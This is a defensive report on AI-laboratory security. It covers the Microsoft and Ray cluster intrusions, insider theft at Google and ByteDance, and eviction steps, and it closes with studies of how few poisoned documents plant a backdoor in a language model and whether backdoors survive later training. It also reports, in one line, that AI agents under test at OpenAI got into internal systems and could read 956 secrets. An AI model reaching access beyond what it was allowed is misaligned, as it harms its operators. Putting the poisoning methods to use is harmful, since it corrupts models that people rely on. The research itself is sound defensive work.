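Microsoft (2024) disclosed on 19 January that the group got in by guessing the password of an old test account. The group used *password spraying*, trying a few common passwords on many accounts instead of many passwords on one. It made too few attempts to trigger the locks that block an account after repeated failures.

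The test account had no multi-factor authentication. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024), company policy would require it if the same team set up the system today. Microsoft had therefore adopted the control that would probably have stopped the attack, but had not applied it to an old, low-priority system.

The test account gave the hackers access to an old test *application*. An application here is a program that a company registers with its login system so that the program can work with company data without an employee logging in each time. This one had extensive permissions in Microsoft's real corporate systems, which a test account should not be able to reach. The hackers created new applications and used the old one to give the new ones access to employees' mailboxes.

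The attackers read what Microsoft called "a very small percentage" of its corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and cybersecurity and legal staff, and copied some emails and attachments. Microsoft did not say how many accounts this was, but at a company of its size it could be many. The attackers first looked for information about their own group, Midnight Blizzard, presumably to learn how much Microsoft knew about it.

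Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. Its investigators found the hackers through records of which programs had opened which mailboxes, helped by their knowledge of the group's habits. A list of suspicious internet addresses would not have been enough, because the hackers sent their traffic through home internet connections that ordinary people also use, and changed them often. A laboratory that doesn't keep records of what its programs read would have had much less evidence to work with.

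In January Microsoft had found no evidence that the hackers had reached source code, AI systems, production systems or customers' systems. In a filing on the same day, Microsoft (2024) told investors that the incident had not materially affected its operations. But on 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get into other systems, or try to, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained secrets that Microsoft and its customers had sent each other, so Microsoft had to warn those customers.

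The two statements are compatible, because the hackers may have used the stolen secrets only after 19 January. Microsoft wrote in March that it had seen the evidence "in recent weeks". It still had no evidence that the hackers had compromised the systems it hosts for customers, and it didn't mention AI systems again.

The March update is more useful for a laboratory. An employee who emails a database password to a colleague leaves a copy in two mailboxes, possibly for years. If someone steals the mail, the company has to find every secret in those messages and cancel it before the thief tries it. Eight weeks after detection, Microsoft was still finding such secrets and contacting the affected customers. The hackers had also stepped up their other efforts, spraying passwords in February at up to ten times the January volume.

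### Why anyone could run programs on exposed Ray clusters

Large AI models need many machines working together, and Ray is widely used open-source software that divides the work among them. Its maker, Anyscale, says Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use it. In March 2024, Oligo Security reported in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* that intruders had taken over Ray clusters at many organisations. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay and didn't identify Uber, Amazon or OpenAI as a victim.

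The intruders didn't need to phish anyone, because Ray runs whatever code its users submit and, at the time, didn't check who they were. Anyone who could connect to a cluster's dashboard, the web page for managing it, could run a program on the cluster. Anyscale expected owners to keep the dashboard on a closed network, but Oligo found that many of the ready-made set-up files companies copied could expose it to the internet. Industry experts whom Oligo consulted hadn't known that the dashboard accepted jobs.

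Oligo wrote that some machines had been compromised for at least seven months, but its published evidence for this is thin. The first mining program it noticed dated from 21 February 2024, about five weeks before the report. The seven-month figure is based on an internet address that had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023, and Oligo concluded only that the breach "might have started" that early. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, also dates the campaign from September 2023, but it cites Oligo and so is not independent evidence.

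The number of victims is also uncertain. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters. Two days after Oligo's disclosure, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 315 affected hosts worldwide (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). The two companies may have counted different things, since a cluster of many machines can expose only one of them to the internet. Some owners may also have closed their clusters after the disclosure.

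Most of the intruders wanted computing power, which they used to mine cryptocurrency. But the machines also gave them access to much more:

- passwords for production databases, and private keys that opened other machines
- tokens for Slack, for the payment service Stripe, and for accounts at OpenAI and Hugging Face
- in many cases, full control of the machine and access to the company's cloud systems
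- models and datasets, including some still in training.

Oligo saw evidence that intruders had copied scrambled passwords from the machines. For most of the other items, it showed only that the intruders could have taken them, and it describes no specific case in which someone stole or altered a model. The Hugging Face tokens are the most worrying for an AI company, because some would have let a thief replace a published model.

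### The dispute over the missing login

Researchers reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023. Anyscale fixed four and rejected the fifth, the lack of a login. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argued that Ray exists to run submitted code, so a person who can reach the dashboard gains nothing they weren't meant to have. Anyscale expected owners to secure the network around the cluster, and feared that users would rely too much on a built-in login and neglect the network. It still promised to add a login later as an extra layer of security.

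After Oligo's report, Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* called the affected clusters "misconfigured" and offered a free tool that checks whether a cluster is reachable from outside. Anyscale warned that a clean result doesn't guarantee that the cluster is unreachable, because a company's network may redirect traffic in ways the tool can't detect.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) still marks the issue as disputed (*CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, 2023). A later entry listed it as a flaw that Ray's new login was switched off by default. The organisation that issued the entry withdrew it, saying this was not a valid flaw under Anyscale's own security model (NVD, *CVE-2025-34351*, 2025).

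Anyscale's argument is reasonable as a matter of definition, since a program meant to run code isn't malfunctioning when it does so, but it is less convincing as a defence of the design. Many of Ray's users are AI researchers with little training in security, and anyone who never reads the documentation is likely to keep the default settings. Oligo points out that many scanning tools skip disputed flaws, so a company could scan its systems, get a clean report and still have an open cluster. A laboratory can avoid this problem by regularly testing which of its machines respond to connections from outside its network.

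Ray gained a built-in login in November 2025, two years after Anyscale promised it. As of August 2026, users still had to switch it on, according to *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026). According to Ray's current documentation, the login is on by default for all clusters from version 2.61. This will help new clusters most, since old ones often go a long time without an upgrade.

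### The second campaign, in 2025

New attackers used the same weakness on a larger scale in November 2025. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), two researchers at the security vendor Oligo, describe this campaign in *ShadowRay 2.0* and think it could have been active since September 2024, more than a year before anyone reported it. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers that outsiders could reach over the internet, compared with a few thousand in the first campaign. The attackers had compromised only some of these servers, and others were *honeypots*, decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers.

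The attackers again mined cryptocurrency, but put more effort into keeping their access. They used only part of each machine's capacity, gave their programs the names of ordinary system services, and hid their use of the graphics chips from Ray's monitoring. In one cluster, the dashboard showed the chips as idle while a hidden program occupied their memory. A laboratory should therefore also measure chip use independently of Ray, for example from the hardware or from power consumption.

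On one server, Lumelsky and Elbaz found 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets that the attackers could access. They also report that the attackers copied database passwords. Another compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

Code-hosting sites shut out the attackers, but this slowed them only briefly. The attackers stored their malicious programs on GitLab until it removed their account on 5 November, and they had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours. The takedowns left the victims' clusters exposed, since only their owners could secure them.

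### Where an intruder's access can survive

The intruders in these cases kept access in several places at once, each of which needs its own search and its own remedy.

| Where the access survives | How defenders find it | How they remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Open sessions | Look for sessions used from unfamiliar devices or places | End every session of the account, on every service |
| Application permissions | List the applications that can read mail, files or code, and find an owner for each | Withdraw the permissions and delete applications that nobody needs |
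| Service accounts | Compare what each account does with the task it exists for | Disable unexplained accounts and replace the credentials of the rest |
| Secrets | Search code, email, notebooks and logs, and check where each secret has been used | Cancel the secret at the service that accepts it |
| Scheduled jobs | Compare the jobs and start-up programs on a machine with an approved list | Rebuild the machine |
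| Machine images | Compare the image with a fresh copy built from trusted sources | Delete it, and replace every machine made from it |

Companies easily overlook application permissions, because an application doesn't log in the way a person does. Microsoft warns that intruders can keep using an application after they lose the account they used to set it up. It advises companies to review the privileges of every user and application, especially those that nobody recognises or still uses. Companies can also limit an application that needs to read mail to specific mailboxes. Microsoft's security products raise an alert when an application that has just received new credentials starts to read far more mail than before.

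An exposed secret remains dangerous until the service that accepts it starts rejecting it. The common mistake is to delete only the visible copy. LiteLLM did this in 2026, when it removed a file containing a key but left the key working.

Scheduled jobs can undo a clean-up within minutes. In the 2025 Ray campaign, a job on each infected machine downloaded the malicious program again every 15 minutes. The attackers had also added their own login keys to some machines. Because an administrator can rarely be sure of having found every such change, rebuilding the machine is safer than repairing it.

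A *machine image* is a master copy from which a company starts new machines. Anything hidden in it is copied to every machine started from it, including replacements for infected machines. Images also spread ordinary mistakes. Oligo found private keys on compromised Ray machines that would open other machines made from the same image. Saglam, who works at Anyscale, advises users to look for outdated versions of Ray in their images. He was writing about a different flaw that let a malicious web page run commands on the laptop of a developer using Ray. Anyscale fixed it in November 2025, but attackers were still exploiting old versions in August 2026.

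### Why a password reset does not remove an intruder

Suppose an intruder infects a researcher's laptop, copies her session token, connects an application to her mailbox, finds a database key in her files and leaves a scheduled job on the training cluster. The company then notices a strange login and resets her password.

The reset prevents the intruder from logging in with the old password. It may also end her sessions, but on some services they continue until they expire. The application has its own credentials, the database has never required her password, and the job runs on its machine whether or not she is logged in, so the intruder keeps at least three of the four routes. If the laptop is still infected, the intruder can also record the new password as she types it.

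The order of the steps matters as well as their number. A sound eviction goes roughly like this:

1. Find out how far the intruder got, and copy the logs to a place the intruder can't reach. Defenders should do this quietly if they can, because an intruder who notices may add new routes or delete evidence.
2. Disconnect the affected machines and suspend the affected accounts, all at about the same time. Closing one route a day gives the intruder time to open another.
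3. End the sessions, withdraw the application permissions, remove unfamiliar login devices and keys, and cancel every secret that the intruder could have read.
4. Close the original way in, such as an exposed dashboard or an account without multi-factor authentication.
5. Rebuild the machines from images that the intruder could not have changed.
6. Issue new passwords and secrets, and only to the rebuilt machines. A new secret on an infected machine is soon a stolen one.
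7. Watch for attempts to use the cancelled credentials. They show that the intruder is still trying, and which secrets the intruder had copied.

The first step has to be short if the intruder is copying model weights or changing training code. Cutting the connection at once may leave some of the intruder's routes undiscovered, but waiting could allow the theft or sabotage to succeed. The third step disrupts work, since programs that depend on a cancelled secret stop working until they get a new one. A laboratory that has practised replacing its secrets can do this in hours instead of weeks.

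Hugging Face's clean-up after the July 2026 attack included most of the later steps. According to GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, the company closed both entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Hugging Face then began to replace other secrets as a precaution, which is sensible when defenders can't establish exactly what an intruder read.

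### Why research clusters are hard to guard

Researchers need to try things quickly, and the usual ways of arranging a cluster for them also help an intruder to stay.

Users of a research cluster often share access. In Ray's new login system, every machine and user on a cluster has the same token. If someone steals it, the laboratory can't tell from the token alone whether a job came from a colleague or the thief. Ray also has no access controls to separate developers on the same cluster. According to its security documentation, whoever runs the platform is responsible for isolating their work. A laboratory can put a gateway in front of the cluster that requires each person to log in with a security key and records who submitted each job. It can also give sensitive projects separate clusters.

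Training jobs may run for weeks, and stopping one wastes expensive computing time. Administrators therefore hesitate to restart machines, install fixes or change credentials while a job is running. Ray's token never expires and can't be changed while a cluster is running, so replacing a stolen token means stopping the cluster. If the job regularly saves its progress, the laboratory can restart it on rebuilt machines and lose only the work since the last save. To access other systems, a job can use credentials that expire after an hour and are replaced automatically while it runs, so a stolen copy soon stops working.

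Researchers also tend to have access to a lot of data, because they can't always predict which dataset an experiment will need. The 240 gigabytes on the exposed Ray server were on a connected shared drive, so the intruders didn't need to break into a second system. A cluster can instead give each job read-only access to just the datasets listed in its request. This slows researchers down slightly when they want to add a dataset, but a laboratory could make adding ordinary data almost automatic and require approval only for the most sensitive collections.

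Finally, secrets accumulate in the tools that researchers use. A *notebook* is a document that combines code, notes and results, and researchers run it piece by piece in a browser. The quickest way to connect a notebook to a data store is to paste in an access key, but the key is then saved in the document and goes to everyone who receives a copy. Saved results can also contain secrets if the code printed them. Oligo found command histories on the compromised Ray machines, and these may also contain passwords that someone typed. Laboratories can scan notebooks and histories for secrets, but it is better to have the notebook request a temporary credential in the user's name, so that researchers don't need to paste in a long-lasting key.

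Long-lived secrets are common well beyond research. GitGuardian reports that 60.4 per cent of identities (accounts belonging to people or programs) held them. Of the valid secrets it first found in 2022, 64 per cent still worked when it tested them again in January 2026. Assuming a steady rate over those three and a half years, owners cancelled only about 12 per cent a year. GitGuardian is a vendor that benefits when companies worry about secrets, and the organisations it examined may differ from AI laboratories. But the 64 per cent figure comes from testing whether old secrets still worked, so it is less open to interpretation than most vendors' statistics.

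In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the company's internal systems and were able to read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

A laboratory that can't replace all its secrets quickly should start with those that open the most systems and have gone unchanged the longest. It can check the logs of the service that accepts each secret to see who still uses it. If nobody has used a secret for months, the laboratory can usually revoke it immediately. If an unknown program has been using a secret, the laboratory may have found an intruder.

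## Employees who misused their own access: Google and ByteDance

Most of a laboratory's systems cannot easily distinguish an engineer who copies files for a rival from an outsider using that engineer's stolen login. Insider cases show how much harm someone can do with an ordinary staff account, and which signs reveal the misuse. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who stole trade secrets from Google. The Chinese technology company ByteDance accused an intern of sabotaging training jobs, but much less is known about that case.

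### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. His job gave him access to these files.

Press reports give different totals because the charges changed. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) gives a total of just over 500 files, and some newspapers still use that figure. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

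The documents described Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They covered how to build systems for training large models. The charges don't mention model weights.

Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had also founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. One of its documents contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform. Ding did not tell Google about either company.

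### Why Google didn't notice sooner

Google monitored its staff more closely than many companies do. It logged certain transfers of data out of its network, including uploads to personal storage. It compared the location of each login with the employee's door badge records, and raised an alert if the two didn't match. It also limited network access for employees travelling to China. Only employees who needed the trade secrets for their work, including Ding, could open them.

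He copied text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. The Department of Justice says this helped him avoid immediate detection but doesn't explain why. It likely worked because the monitoring tracked the original files and the PDFs were new files.

The slow pace probably helped too, because a thousand files over 346 days is about three a day, and a daily limit that lets engineers work normally would rarely catch that. A running total of the files sent to each personal account would have been a better test, because an engineer has little reason to send hundreds of work documents to a personal account.

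Google's logs did contain the evidence, but nobody searched them until the end of 2023:

| Date | Event, according to the indictment |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2023 | Ding, in China, uploads more files to a second personal account |
| 4, 6 and 8 December | A colleague scans Ding's badge at his American office |
| 8 December | Ding tells a Google investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signs a statement that he has deleted all copies |
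| 14 December | Ding books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |
| 26 December | Ding resigns |
| 29 December | Google learns that he has presented himself to investors as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspends his access, searches his activity and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home |

The three weeks between 8 and 29 December are the most instructive. Google had caught an upload and questioned Ding, but the indictment mentions no search of his earlier activity at that point. According to the Department of Justice, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so after he had signed the statement. A search on 8 December would have shown that the statement was false. Google couldn't have undone the uploads, but it could have suspended him and called the FBI three weeks earlier.

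The colleague who scanned Ding's badge was an intern, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The scans made Ding seem to be at the office, but if he logged in from a Chinese internet address on one of those days, the mismatch should have triggered Google's location alert. The indictment doesn't say whether the alert went off.

Ding was also unusually open about his plans. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" for technology he had allegedly stolen. A thief who avoided investor conferences might have taken the files and left Google without raising suspicion.

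### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Much of the evidence for that, such as his application to a Chinese talent programme, came from months after the main uploads. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reports that Chhabria found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

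On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to repay more than $189,000. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Reports differ on the size of an additional fine, which was $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* but $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

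Chhabria's descriptions of the theft also differ. In his August ruling, he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026), but at the sentencing he described a "systematic, brazen effort". Either way, the theft continued for almost a year at a company with extensive monitoring.

Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). His theft convictions stand for now, but the courts have not established that he acted for the Chinese state.

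### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and trains large AI models, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with training jobs in a research project. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models.

Posts on Chinese social media had described a much larger incident, with about 8,000 chips affected and losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called such claims seriously exaggerated. Neither side published evidence that would establish how large the incident was.

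In November 2024 the state-owned newspaper *Legal Weekly* reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The claim is far below the rumoured losses, but a company might sue only for what it expects to prove. The case appears to have no public judgment, so ByteDance's accusation remains unproven.

If ByteDance is right, an intern's account was enough to damage other people's training runs. Failed jobs attract attention because researchers investigate crashes, but a saboteur who wanted a model to learn something harmful would let the jobs finish. Defenders might struggle to repair the model even if they found the problem. After a multi-year American research programme on hidden behaviours planted in models, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that completely removing such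 behaviours is still an unsolved problem.

A laboratory can make this kind of sabotage harder by giving interns write access only to their own projects and requiring a second person to approve changes to shared training code. It also needs a record of who changed each shared file, so that when several unrelated jobs fail, engineers can look for recent changes to the files those jobs have in common.

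### Fraudulent remote hiring

An outsider can also become an employee under a false name. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean, posing as an American software engineer, for its internal AI team. The applicant had passed four video interviews, and had also passed a background check because the stolen identity belonged to a real person. KnowBe4's security software raised an alarm when someone began loading malware onto the new work laptop, and the company cut the laptop off within about half an hour. It reported no loss of data.

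The people behind such schemes often have help inside the United States. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept the companies' laptops in her home and the workers controlled them from abroad, so their logins appeared to come from Arizona.

Employers can best catch this by meeting the new employee in person. The employee can collect the laptop and security key at an office, where someone compares their face with an identity document. If that isn't possible, the company can send the equipment only to a verified address, and look for remote-control software or several employees' laptops on one home connection. It should also call references on phone numbers it found itself. Since any of these checks can fail, new remote staff should start without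 access to sensitive code.

### Telling an insider from a stolen account

Some warning signs appear in both kinds of case, while others help with only one:

| Sign | Real insider | Stolen account |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar device or location | Usually absent, since the employee uses their own laptop | Often present, unless the intruder works through the employee's infected laptop |
| New login device or connected application | Seldom needed | Common, because the intruder wants to keep access |
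| Unusual volume | Useful, especially as a total over months | Useful, and often sudden |
| Access without a work purpose | Useful, but the employee can invent a purpose | Useful, and often clearer, because the intruder doesn't know the job |
| An undisclosed second employer | Strong reason to investigate | No help |

A laboratory that looks only for strange logins will therefore miss most real insiders. Checks on volume and purpose cover both cases, but checks on purpose are hard to automate. A program can record that an engineer opened a chip design, but someone who knows the engineer's work has to judge whether that made sense.

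If an intruder has hijacked an account, its owner can usually settle the matter in one phone call by saying that they never opened the files. A real insider has reason to lie, and the call would warn them. At first the security team doesn't know which case it has, so it should search the account's history before it calls. If it has to suspend the account, it can do so without accusing anyone, since an honest employee with a stolen login needs the same protection.

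### False alarms

Real misuse is rare, so even an accurate monitoring system mostly flags innocent people. Suppose 2,000 employees can open sensitive material and two of them misuse it in a given year. Over that year the system flags 90 per cent of those who misuse their access, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. On average:

- employees flagged correctly: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- employees flagged wrongly: 1,998 × 0.01 ≈ 20
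- share of flagged employees who did something wrong: 1.8 ÷ 21.8 ≈ 8 per cent.

About 11 of every 12 flagged employees are innocent, even with an optimistic false-alarm rate of 1 per cent a year. If the system wrongly flagged 1 per cent of employees each month, independently of earlier months, it would flag about 227 innocent people at least once in a year.

A second check greatly reduces the number of innocent employees under suspicion. Suppose a reviewer who knows the team's work clears 95 per cent of the innocent employees flagged in the first calculation, but also wrongly clears 20 per cent of the guilty. That leaves about 1.4 real cases for every innocent person, but the two checks together catch only 72 per cent of the misuse, compared with 90 per cent for the first check alone. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the unusual job that leads the system to flag an engineer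 may also make the reviewer suspicious.

Reducing access also reduces false alarms. If only 100 employees could open the material, the same system would wrongly flag about one person a year.

### Vetting, nationality and trust

Gekker and colleagues include personnel vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities among the field's priorities, though leaders did not rate it among the ten most important. Vetting at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, who began copying files three years after joining Google. Repeated checks on finances, travel and outside work might have found his Chinese companies, but they intrude much more on employees' lives. It seems reasonable to reserve them for the few people who can single-handedly copy model weights or change training code, and to ask everyone else only to declare outside jobs.

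Security reviews can easily turn into suspicion of a nationality. The US Justice Department's China Initiative led to mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, which rights groups criticised, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022, according to The Wire China. In Ding's case, Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the case go ahead, and in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 also reported.

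Selecting employees for suspicion by nationality is unfair, often illegal, and works badly. If both offenders in the example above belonged to a group of 400 employees from one country, the other 398 would still be innocent. Attackers who steal logins choose accounts for what they can open, so a laboratory that concentrated on one nationality would also watch the wrong accounts. Rules based on location are easier to justify. Google's limits on network access from China apply to every employee who travels there, but they fall hardest on people with family in the country, and they didn't prevent Ding's upload in December 2023.

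Monitoring also reduces employees' privacy, and the extent depends on what the laboratory collects. Records of which files an account opened and where it sent them would have been enough to expose Ding's uploads. Reading private messages adds much less security and does more harm, because employees who expect it may stop discussing safety concerns or admitting mistakes. A laboratory can limit the harm by telling staff what it records, deleting the records after a fixed period, and requiring a second person's approval before an investigator searches someone's history. Investigators hold powerful accounts, so the laboratory should log their searches too.

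## How little altered training data it takes: the 250-document experiment

A saboteur may need to alter very little of a model's training data to teach it something harmful. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 altered documents, mixed into billions of words of ordinary text, were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. Control of a laboratory's data-filtering code is therefore valuable to an intruder.

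### What data-filtering code does

Developers collect most of a language model's training text from the public web. This is far too much text for people to read, so developers use programs to filter it.

| What the filters remove | What can happen if they fail |
|---|---|
| Repeated text | The model memorises passages, and the laboratory wastes computing time |
| Low-quality text, such as spam and broken pages | The model writes and reasons less well |
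| Personal data | The model may reveal someone's private details |
| Dangerous material, such as technical text about biological weapons | The model may learn to help with serious harm |

These filters discard most of the text they process. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested the filters behind Dolma 3, a public training dataset. They planted comments in copies of real web pages, then ran the filters on the extracted text. About 29 per cent of the pages passed the basic rules, such as those on length and repetition. Of those, 40 per cent passed the language check, and 47 per cent of the remainder passed the quality check. Overall, 5.5 per cent of the pages passed all three.

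However, the filters were meant to catch poor text, not tampering. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rates.

Most web pages have no comment section, and some comments disappear when a program extracts a page's text. Accounting for all this, Graf and colleagues estimated that an attempt to plant a comment on a given page had about a 0.13 per cent chance of getting it into the training data. An outsider would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 altered documents into the data. An intruder who can edit the filtering code or the stored data avoids nearly all of this work.

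Mistakes in the data are also hard to find after training, because a model contains no readable list of the documents it learned from. According to Reese and colleagues, planted behaviours stay dormant in normal tests. Searching the weights for unusual patterns works fairly well on small models but much less well on large ones. Working backwards to find the input that triggers the behaviour was more successful in their programme, but a large language model accepts too many possible inputs for this to be practical.

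### The experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion *parameters* (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents at random into each model's training data. Larger models received more ordinary text, at the usual rate of about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest learned from 260 billion tokens. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

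The altered documents gave the models a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The cue made the models produce gibberish. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure and appears without further training.

The researchers measured the backdoor's effect using *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the cue as a clear breakdown. With 250 altered documents, models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200, but still wrote normally without the cue. The backdoor failed with 100 altered documents.

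The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into a useful assistant. They used altered examples to teach Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a cue was present. The number of altered examples needed changed little when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, so a breach at a company like Mercor could affect what a model learns, as well as giving information to a rival.

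### Why a constant number was the surprise

The same 250 documents worked on both the smallest and the largest model. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger models safer simply because they learn from more text. With documents of the length used in this experiment, that share would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

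Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models don't need more altered documents because they learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text. This probably plays a part, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the number needed also stayed about the same when they kept the model at 600 million parameters and trained it on up to four times as much data.

A filter's percentage score can therefore be misleading. A filter that catches 99 per cent of 25,000 altered documents still lets 250 through.

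Anthropic argued that publishing the result would help defenders more than attackers. Its reasons were that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into the data, not by how much they had to write, and that attackers have to act first, while defenders can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. This argument is reasonable for attackers who post text on the web, but it is much less reassuring about an intruder with a data engineer's permissions, who already has access and may be able to change the data after the laboratory has inspected it.

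### Limits of the result

Producing gibberish is much less harmful than stealing data or sabotaging code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the experiment doesn't by itself prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model. This is correct, and Anthropic made much the same point when it published the study, noting that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant unsafe code or disable a model's safety training. UK AISI's announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, was less careful. It mentions data theft as something a backdoor might do, but doesn't mention that the tested backdoor only produced gibberish.

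Gibberish may also be easier to remove than false claims. Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

The models were also far smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the number of documents needed stays constant at much larger sizes. It was constant from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, about a twentyfold range. That makes a sudden change just above 13 billion unlikely, but it is weak evidence about models many times larger.

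The biggest gap is that Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the later stages. They taught an open 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a cue, then continued training it on clean data. This slowly weakened the behaviour, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the altered examples. They had too few cases to explain why the rates differed.

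### Extensions and objections in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed two of these gaps by planting a harmful behaviour and then putting the models through several stages of later training on clean data. The finished models were *agents*, able to run commands on a computer. The cue was meant to make them download and run an attacker's program. The altered text made up 0.1 per cent of the original training data. Hu and colleagues tested a cue that might occur in an ordinary request and a rare one that an attacker would have to insert. The table shows how often the behaviour survived.

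| Model size | Ordinary cue | Rare cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the shares of test requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command. This counts success generously, though Hu and colleagues argue that a widely used agent would encounter the cue many times. Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. At 4 billion parameters, the altered models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model.

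The result is strong evidence that later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. It is weaker evidence that a few hundred documents are enough to plant a harmful backdoor, because the altered 0.1 per cent of this dataset was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the rare cue worked on 1.4 per cent of requests, compared with 20 per cent in a comparable run with the full 500,000. The documents were short, so 2,500 of them contained about as much text as the 250 in the earlier experiment. This suggests that harmful actions are harder to plant than gibberish, at least if they have to survive later training, although the 1.4 per cent comes from a single training run.

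Hu and colleagues also gave every model the same amount of data, so their experiment can't show whether the number of altered documents or their share of the data is what matters as datasets grow.

The evidence is also mixed on whether larger models retain planted behaviour better. They did in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one of 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. The results may differ because the researchers planted different kinds of behaviour. Fine-tuning constantly exercises a model's general preferences, but it rarely includes a backdoor's cue, so it has little chance to correct the response to that cue. This is only a plausible explanation,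 and neither experiment used models close to frontier size.

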